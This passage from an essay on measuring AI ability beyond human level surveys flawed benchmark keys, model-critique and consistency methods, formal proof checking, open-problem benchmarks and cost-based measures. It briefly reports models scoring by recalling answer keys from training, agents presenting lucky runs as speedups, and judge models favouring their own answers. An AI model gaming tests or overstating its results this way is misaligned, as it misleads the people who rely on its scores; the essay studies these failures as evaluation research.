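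Self-driving cars are easier to mark because anyone can count accidents. Manheim says they already have fewer accidents than human drivers do. But the cars have to obey the speed limit, so the count does not show whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage.

### Errors in the keys of hard tests

The answer keys of several leading AI benchmarks have turned out to be well under 95 percent correct. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI originally estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review.

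A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were about as common among the 50 hardest problems (38 percent) as among the other 300 (43 percent).

The final figure is about eight times the original estimate. The two may not cover the same kinds of error, since a badly worded problem can still have the right stored answer. But a program marks the test, and it gives no credit for a final answer that doesn't match the stored one. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67 percent on the old version.

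Software tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A system changes the program, and hidden tests check whether the change works. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, a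 name the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

These 138 problems were not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, about 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer would score at most about 84 percent, and the best systems had reached 80.9 percent.

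A system can exceed that limit if it has seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an option, edit_only, that its description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce parts of the official solutions or task descriptions from memory. A model can gain marks here by matching the answer key, as the system that copied the radiologists' mistakes did.

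OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro, and its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of those tasks are broken too. According to NeuronFeed, the estimate covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

As the best systems improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty problems make up a growing share of what they still get wrong. An examiner who looks only at these failures can easily mistake faults in the test for limits of the systems. People could still recognise these faults by examining the problems closely, but marking becomes much harder when even close examination doesn't reveal them.

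### The post-comprehension regime

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which ordinary benchmarks no longer measure any significant improvement in the best language models. They list four conditions, at least one of which must be true:

1. People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
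2. No trustworthy answer key exists. A model can propose an answer, but people cannot in practice verify it.
3. People cannot judge a whole solution, for example because it is a very long proof.
4. People cannot tell how difficult a question is. A question may seem hard because it needs a new idea, or only because it is ambiguous or has no answer.

The last condition follows from being unable to solve the question. A mathematician who fails to find a proof after a month may be missing an idea or trying to prove something false, and usually only a solution would show which.

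Marro and colleagues write that people can no longer reliably produce hard questions with verified answers. The correction of FrontierMath supports the weaker claim that experts could not reliably produce such questions without help. They could repair most of the faulty problems after an AI-assisted review had pointed them out.

### Letting models criticise one another

Their remedy depends on the fact that finding an error for someone is often harder than checking it. A reader who could not certify a 50-page proof may still be able to check a claim that line 12 divides by zero. Marro and colleagues therefore have models look for errors and ask people to rule only on specific accusations. The procedure works as follows:

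1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold a single criticism, the question is dropped.
3. The other models answer the remaining questions.
4. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or names a specific error in it. It may also object that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in a reasonable time.
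5. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each. Models that took no part in the exchange then vote on it, and people decide if the vote is not unanimous.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. Marro and colleagues then estimate how good each model is at answering questions and at setting them. The chance that an answer succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ))),

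where β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the model that set the question, and δ allows for one question being harder than others by the same model. This is the curve from item response theory, with α + δ in place of the question's difficulty, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

A trial of the method used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The models produced 271 usable questions. Each question went to the seven models that had not written it, which gave 1,897 results. The last column below uses a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth.

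| Model | Usable questions out of 44 | Answers that GPT-5.4 considered correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 97.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44 | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 15.7% |

The estimated answering strengths put the same four models at the top. They predicted 92 percent of the results that Marro and colleagues had held back, compared with 65 percent for always guessing the more common result. The rank correlations between the estimated strengths and scores on three mathematics competitions were between 0.82 and 0.85. But the top four models scored at least 82 percent on every competition and the others at most 28 percent, so any reasonable method would have separated those two groups.

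Marro and colleagues also tested whether a judge could be much weaker than the systems being compared. When they replaced the human judges with models, including GPT-3.5, the rankings hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had judged only 44 of the 1,897 results, too few for different verdicts to change the rankings much. Models had settled the other disputes by vote, upholding 566 of the critics' objections and rejecting 10, so the experiment contained few false accusations that might have fooled a weak judge.

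The questions were also within human understanding. The published samples are mostly graduate exercises, such as finding the singular points of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴. All the human judges had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use language models for help. They spent about 90 hours on their rulings. The results are good evidence that the method can replace an answer key when people could have written one, but we can't yet tell how well it works on questions people can't understand.

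Surviving criticism also does not prove that an answer is right, because every critic may have missed an error. For the same reason, Marro and colleagues could not estimate a model's skill at setting questions separately from its skill at finding errors. They accept that a better critic may later overturn an answer, and suggest rerunning the old questions as critics improve.

The method also requires a subject where someone can point to an error. Mathematics and programming are suitable because a counterexample or a failed test is usually easy to check. A critic of an economic policy can rarely name a step that every competent judge would agree is wrong.

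If a superintelligence answered every question that the other models set, only the statistical assumptions would limit its estimated strength, as with a full score on any test. A correct proof that no judge could follow would fail, because an objection that an answer can't be checked in a reasonable time counts against the model that gave the answer. The score therefore partly measures how well a system explains itself to less able ones, which is a useful skill but different from finding the proof.

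### Looking for contradictions

An examiner can sometimes show that an agent is wrong without knowing what is right. If a forecaster gives a party a 60 percent chance of winning an election and a 50 percent chance of not winning, the chances add up to 110 percent. We therefore know before anyone votes that at least one must be wrong by 5 points or more. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such consistency checks in 2023 as a way to test systems more capable than their examiners.

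The examiner can run a similar check on the scans by showing the system the same scan twice under different file names. If the system finds cancer only once, one reading is wrong. A system that makes random mistakes on 5 percent of scans would contradict itself on about 9.5 percent of such pairs. This check does not use the radiologists' key, so a perfect reader is not penalized for disagreeing with the radiologists where they are wrong.

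A system that never reports cancer would pass a consistency check, because it gives the same answer every time. Consistency checks find random mistakes and careless reasoning, but not mistakes that a system makes consistently. They also have a ceiling, since no system can have fewer than zero contradictions.

Marro and colleagues used a check of this kind on their own results. They had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, in which no critic had shown either answer to be wrong. It found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs, about 4 percent, so each of those pairs contained at least one wrong answer that the critics had not caught. The contradiction rate was 14.5 to 18.3 percent in pairs involving GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4 percent when both answers came from the top four models.

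Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. The low rate could also arise because the top models make the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related problem in training. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, but the less the reward depends on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to errors that several answers share.

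### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Examiners can also ask questions that nobody has answered and work out later how to mark the responses. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old and had attracted enough interest. Language models and human reviewers then removed questions that were unclear or too easy. Most of the remaining questions are about science or mathematics, but some are about history or science fiction.

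Because there was no answer key, Nie and colleagues used language models to screen the answers. In their standard procedure, a model first tries to work out the question from the answer alone, which catches answers to a different question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. The model repeats each check three times, and the answer must pass every time.

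Several versions of such screening were tested on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, with the answer key hidden from the models. The best version combined two models. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that this version accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right. An accepted answer therefore had a 40 percent chance of being right, compared with 13 percent across all 500, but the screening also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

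This version had an overall accuracy of 85.4 percent. Rejecting every answer would have been more accurate, at 87 percent, because so few of the answers were right.

The best model, o3-pro, gave answers that passed the standard screening for 15 percent of the unsolved questions. For 144 questions, at least one model's answer passed. By September 2025, human experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, had checked answers to 91 of these and accepted answers to 10. The true proportion of correct answers may be higher, because refuting a wrong answer is easier than confirming a right one, so the experts finished checking more of the wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that do not exist.

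The screening models did not reliably put systems in the right order, which a marker might do even while misjudging individual answers. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models using six screening methods, four of the five came first under at least one method. Models also tended to overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same company. The most thorough method removed most of this bias and gave the right order on the test with known answers, but nobody can confirm that it does so on unsolved questions.

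Nie and colleagues therefore do not rank models by the screening alone, and leave the final decision to human reviewers on a public website. This works for answers that a specialist can follow. If a question was easy but had attracted no expert, an answer to it can still be valuable, but it is poor evidence of superhuman ability. Models newer than the 2025 ones in these experiments will probably answer more of the questions. Reviewers would then have more right answers to confirm, which is the slower part of their work.

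### Checking proofs by program

In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the human marker. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding why the proof works, so Lean could pass a 100,000-page proof that no mathematician would ever finish reading. A system can therefore get credit for a correct proof even if its examiners can't follow it.

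The checker establishes only that the proof is valid for the statement someone typed in. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, says that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two others, and likewise for higher powers. If the person who enters it forgets to exclude zero, a system can correctly refute the entered statement by pointing out that 0³ + 1³ = 1³, but this does not refute the theorem.

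Epoch AI took this risk into account when it built a set of 68 problems in Lean. A Google project had already translated 50 of the statements, and an AI system translated the other 18 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers those 18 fairly simple and found no faults in a first review, but warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof solves the general problem. They argue, among other things, that people could check a short proof without a program, and that a proof too long to read forces us to trust the AI system that wrote it. This seems mistaken, because the checker is a separate program that rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them. People still have to trust the checker and read the statement being proved, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

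Their other objections are stronger. Even in mathematics, translating an ordinary proof into a formal one often takes more work than finding it did, and many important tasks cannot be translated at all. A doctor can't write down in Lean what counts as the best treatment for a patient. Where a formal statement is possible, the checker can mark proofs from an agent of any ability, but it only accepts or rejects them. To use it to find a system better than the best mathematicians, an examiner needs statements that people can write down correctly but have not managed to prove.

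## Unsolved problems and scores without a maximum

An examiner can set a problem that no mathematician has solved and still mark the answer, provided the answer is easier to check than to find. For example, the examiner does not need to know the factors of a 300-digit number in advance, because a computer can instantly multiply two proposed factors together. Premise 5 is wrong about marking for problems like this. They can test ability beyond that of the best people, and people can still tell a right answer from a wrong one. How much a solution reveals about a system's ability depends on who chose the problem, who had tried it before and what resources the attempt used.

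### Open problems with a checking program

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial meets this requirement, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, no known technique could find one that does, even with large-scale search.

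Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed the pilot problems how long the person best suited to each problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. The shortest guesses were one to four weeks, and the longest were three to ten years. These guesses are the best human baseline the benchmark has, but the mathematicians generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

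Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that each leading system gets four attempts at every problem. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores, and it retires a problem once somebody solves it, because a later solution would not be a discovery. It estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a system may fail because the task is impossible. A verifier can confirm that a polynomial works, but it can't confirm that no such polynomial exists.

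Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* had also removed five problems by mid-September 2026, according to its change log. Two had verifiers that would have missed correct solutions, two turned out not to be important enough, and one may have had no counterexample small enough to check.

When a problem does get solved, it may be unclear who solved it. A team of mathematicians working with AI found the M23 polynomial in August 2026, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI counted the problem as solved by humans. A month later it introduced the label "human + AI" for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. The label is a sensible way to record how a problem was solved, but an examiner can't tell from such a result what the system would have done without the team.

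### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested systems that had to work alone on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 that were still open. These became Epoch AI's set of 68 Lean problems. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture, so a false one can still be solved. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

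Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

On these scores alone, we can't tell whether Astra is better than any one of the others. If two equally able models shared two successes at random, the same model would get both of them about half the time. Epoch AI also ran Astra on most of the problems again, with larger budgets and different settings, and the repeats are more informative. Including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

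| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300. The other four models had all failed at both, so the difference on those two problems is probably real, although the other models had only one attempt at each.

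Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best construction before Astra's, the largest number was about 22 percent of 2^n. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as we like, so the answer is no.

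The share of problems solved depends heavily on the money spent. The benchmark run solved 3 percent of the set for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together solved 7 percent for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any.

Even the $300 limit was hard to enforce. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded Astra's $405 disproof of problem 1, which would have raised its score from 2 to 3.

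The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because the models also had to write their proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### The Endless Exam

A system either solves one of the Erdős problems or fails, so two systems that solve none get the same score even if one came much closer. Optimisation problems allow finer scoring because one valid answer can be better than another. Epoch AI recommended them in May 2026, partly because a benchmark made of them is not necessarily saturated when a system matches the human result.

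Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, built a benchmark from 14 families of problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a graph, a code or a set of points. Each family can produce larger problems by changing a few numbers, and the main evaluation uses 69 instances. To Zhang's knowledge, nobody knows the best possible answer to any of them. A program checks that the object is valid and measures its size or quality, a. The score compares this with a reference result, h:

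r = a / h when larger is better, and r = h / a when smaller is better.

An invalid answer scores 0, an answer equal to the reference scores 1, and a better answer scores above 1, with no maximum. The overall score is 100 times the average of these scores.

Cap sets are one of the families. The task is to collect as many different 12-digit strings as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, without including a line. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For two-digit strings, the maximum is four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11.

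With strings of six digits, the best collection has 112 strings, which has been proved to be the largest possible. In an additional experiment on larger problems, Astra used this collection to build one for 12 digits. It joined each of the 112 strings to every string in the collection, including itself, which gave 112 × 112 = 12,544 strings. If three of these formed a line, their first halves would either form a line or be identical, and so would their second halves. The collection of 112 contains no lines, so both halves would have to be identical, and the three strings would be the same string. The checking program therefore needs to examine only the 112 short strings.

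The best published result for 12 digits is 12,928 strings, so Astra's score was 12,544 / 12,928, or 0.97. The proven upper bound is 50,571, but it may be unattainable, so nobody knows how far the best result can be improved.

Zhang also measures how far an answer moves from the reference towards the proven bound, b. When larger is better, the gap closed is

g = max(0, ln(a/h) / ln(b/h)).

The gap closed is 0 for any answer no better than the reference and 1 for an answer that reaches the bound. It is calculated with logarithms so that each doubling counts equally. For example, one task asks for strings of 64 digits such that any three strings have at least one position where all three digits differ. Astra found 177,147 strings, nine times the reference of 19,683, so it scored 9. But the bound is about 370 billion, or about 18.9 million times the reference, so the gap closed was ln(9) / ln(18.9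 million), or about 13 percent.

### Twenty-nine ties and no new records

For 30 of the 69 instances, the reference is the best published result. For the other 39, it is the best result from Zhang's own algorithms, which may be weaker than what mathematicians have published. Three models attempted all 69 with code and web access:

| Model | Best published results matched, out of 30 | Best published results beaten | Overall score | Average gap closed |
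|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 0 | 143 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 0 | 180 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 0 | 119 | 4.7% |

The last column covers the 64 instances with proven bounds. Astra's 6.3 percent there is poor evidence that an enormous amount of room remains above the best published results. A tie with the reference counts as zero, so the 30 instances with published results contributed nothing. The score comes entirely from the other 34, where Astra averaged about 12 percent.

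Some of the bounds are also too loose to be informative. In one task, the system selects squares on a 138-by-138 grid while avoiding a certain pattern of three. The bound is 19,044, the total number of squares, but a full grid contains the pattern, so no system could reach the bound.

When a score has no maximum, a few very large values can decide the overall ranking. Astra's nine-fold improvement on a single task contributed 13 of its 143 points. Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, but Zhang reports that its advantage came mainly from that same task and one family of geometry problems.

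Only the 30 instances with published results could show superhuman ability. On these, the three models averaged 0.998, 0.985 and 0.961. Scores above 1 were possible, yet all three averages fell just below 1, as they would have on a test with a ceiling.

One possible explanation is that the published results are already close to the best attainable, as Premise 3 would suggest. The proven bounds support this for some problems and leave it open for others:

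| Problem | Best published result | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest groups of 7 that cover 18 items in the required way | 126 | 111 |
| Largest graph with at most 4 links per point and 5 steps between points | 364 | 485 |
| Largest cap set for strings of 10 digits | 2,432 | 5,619 |
| Longest Schur colouring with 7 colours | 1,696 | 13,699 |

Nobody can improve the first result by more than 12 percent, but the last could in principle be eight times larger. A Schur colouring gives each whole number from 1 to N a colour so that no two numbers have the same colour as their sum. With eight colours, the largest known N rose from 5,041 to 5,286 in 2021 and to 5,362 in 2026, so the earlier records were not optimal.

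AI systems have broken some such records. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly modifies programs that search for constructions and keeps the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The 30 published results in the Endless Exam may be optimal more often than the earlier records for those 67 problems, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

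Another explanation is that the models were no better than the mathematicians who had worked on these problems. The models' results were no better, but they had only two hours and a modest computer for each instance. A system that independently matched 29 published results in two hours each would be extraordinarily able, and its failure to beat any of them would tell us little about what it could do in a month.

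The models may also have found known constructions on the web, since mathematicians publish tables of the best results for several of these families. Astra averaged 0.998 on the 30 instances with code and web access, and 0.76 with neither. Without them, its graph for the second problem in the table had 203 points instead of 364. A system that searched independently would probably fall short of some records and pass others, so 29 exact ties look more like retrieval than discovery. But independent work can also produce exact ties when a result is optimal or has a natural structure, as the collection of 112 strings does.

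Zhang's comparison can't separate the benefit of looking things up from the benefit of running programs, because the models got code and web access together. A run with code but no web access would help. Even then, a model might remember a construction from its training data, and only a result better than every published one would rule that out.

### Why unsolved problems make weak controls

People score zero on a set of unsolved problems because the set includes only problems they have failed to solve. A system that is only their equal can therefore look superior. Suppose two equally able mathematicians each solve 60 out of 100 problems, and their successes are unrelated. If an examiner keeps only the 40 problems that the first one failed, the second will have solved about 24 of them. The first then scores 0 percent and the second about 60 percent, although neither is better.

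The bias shrinks as more people try each problem, because if 50 specialists have failed to solve a problem, a 51st of the same ability would probably fail too. FrontierMath: Open Problems reports its contributors' estimates that 2 to 4 mathematicians had seriously attempted some of the pilot problems and 50 to 100 had attempted others. Solving a problem from the second group is much better evidence of superhuman ability.

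It is hard to tell beforehand whether a problem is difficult or only neglected, as with the unanswered questions in UQ. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He chose the 68 to avoid such problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed.

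The first problem that AI solved in FrontierMath: Open Problems shows how uncertain judgments of a problem's importance are. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it in 2019 and tried several times to solve it without success, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting, and he planned to write up the AI's solution for publication. A few months later, Epoch AI removed the problem after deciding that it had never been important enough to include.

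No human group has also worked under the same conditions. Mathematicians have had decades to think about the Erdős problems, but nobody has given a group of them $300 and 72 hours for each one. A specialist paid $150 an hour could work for two hours on that budget and would almost certainly solve nothing. Mathematicians had also failed to solve problem 1 in 90 years with no limit on cost. Neither comparison shows how Astra would do against people with the same resources.

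An examiner can't reuse a problem once its solution is public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, two months after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems whose solutions a model could have seen in training and to compare models on the rest. This makes the comparison fair, but the remaining problems are fewer and probably harder, so a later model's score of 3 percent will not be equivalent to Astra's.

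A fixed set of problems still has a large advantage over announcements of individual successes, because it shows how many problems a system failed as well as how many it solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls this a "denominator".

### OpenAI's results without a denominator

OpenAI has announced far more impressive results than any of these benchmarks have recorded, but the conditions make them hard to interpret as tests. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao said that evidence of this kind had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI conceded that its process for one earlier set of proofs was "not as clean as we would like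 in a properly controlled evaluation".

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If OpenAI tried 20 problems, the system solved half of them, at about $4,000 per solution. If it tried 1,000, the system solved 1 percent, at about $200,000 per solution.

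The choice of problems may have mattered as much as the model. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models could prove at least one of the ten results once people knew which problem to give them. Readers could not have learned this from OpenAI's announcement alone.

A month later, OpenAI claimed a much larger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether smooth motion can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for up to 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of continuous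 work by one agent.

The agents used an existing approach, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed it. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress and adopted his method. OpenAI denied this. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how hard it is to separate a system's contribution from that of the people whose work it builds on.

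OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, which anyone can check. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

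In the same month, OpenAI released more than 700 further proofs. Epoch AI says these solved many of the 68 Erdős problems at once, and it links to them as outside solutions that do not count towards any model's score. The proofs are good evidence that an AI system can now solve far more of those problems than Astra did in Epoch AI's attempts. But we can't compare the two rates, because OpenAI's agents did not follow Epoch AI's rules, including the $300 limit. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel has since recommended that AI companies publish information on how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

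On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more major results, including part of the Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied with the proof that the theory exists, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page text, which OpenAI had not published.

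Work with Anthropic's models has led to claims of similar importance. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. That day, he and Buckmaster also claimed that a fluid can break down even with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that Alpöge had chosen the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude had supplied key steps. It added that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the Lean statements matched the original problems. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the Riemann proof, so the proof's status is unclear.

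If even a few of these proofs are correct, they are stronger evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics than any exam score, because many of the best mathematicians had tried these problems for decades. The lack of controls matters much less for this conclusion than for a comparison between systems, because a company that hides a thousand failures has still solved the problem. But its success doesn't show how often the system would solve other problems of the same difficulty, or whether a rival's system would have done as well with the same resources.

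### What people would have to pay for the same result

Another approach is to estimate what it would cost people to match the system's result. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. METR measures how much an agent improves the score as it spends more money, and estimates how much people would improve it with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up with the agent.

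Suppose people need to spend $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. An agent finds a 1 percent improvement for $500 and then finds nothing more, however much it spends. With $500, people would achieve only 0.2 percent, but with $2,500 they match the agent, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. METR's time horizon depends only on whether an agent finishes each task, while the horizon in this example also depends on the size of each improvement. Fewer runs can therefore be enough to detect differences between agents.

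METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Estimates from two prolific contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents six times, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000.

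GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had only picked out lucky runs, and their final programs were no faster when METR tested them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with horizons in the thousands of dollars, which is small compared with what people had already put into the contest. METR estimates that only about 70 percent of the best models' changes would have been acceptable to the contest's maintainer.

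These figures are rough. If people actually need $5,000 for each 1 percent, the agent in the example has a horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500, though it is no more capable. METR expects that such errors would not change the ranking of the models. An agent may also look better than it is if its developer trained it on the contest, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ruled out. It may look worse if earlier agents have already made the improvements it would have found. The method works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, so it would be poorly suited to a search for a new mathematical idea.

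The horizon exists only if people eventually catch up, which is a bigger limitation for measuring superintelligence. METR explains that current agents do better than people on small budgets because they quickly find certain kinds of improvement, then fall behind when these run out. A superintelligence might stay ahead at every budget, which would leave its horizon undefined. METR suggests measuring the cost of each 1 percent of improvement instead. An agent that spent $50 where people spent $2,500 would be 50 times cheaper, and this ratio has no maximum.

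But the ratio still requires a result that people could also achieve. If an agent sped up the program more than people could, however much they spent, there would be no human cost to compare, and the examiner could compare the agent's costs only with those of other machines.

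## Tests that do not use people as the measure

Proving a famous conjecture is evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but a superintelligence must also be far better than people in nearly every other field. Testing for that requires tasks from many fields and a way to combine the results on a scale that extends above the best people. The most ambitious proposal for such a test makes no reference to people.

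### The Legg-Hutter measure

An IQ score compares a person with a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) objected that such a comparison would not work for machines, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots.

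In their scheme, an agent acts in an environment, which is a computer program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward replaces instructions, because some machines don't understand language, much as psychologists use food to show a rat what they want. An environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or a simulated stock market. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

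where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could run, V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.

K measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print the letters AB a million times, so that text has a small K even though it is long. A million letters chosen at random have no pattern that would allow a shorter program, so any program that prints them must contain nearly all of the text. Similarly, an environment that rewards the agent for always pressing the left button has a much smaller K than one that simulates a hospital.

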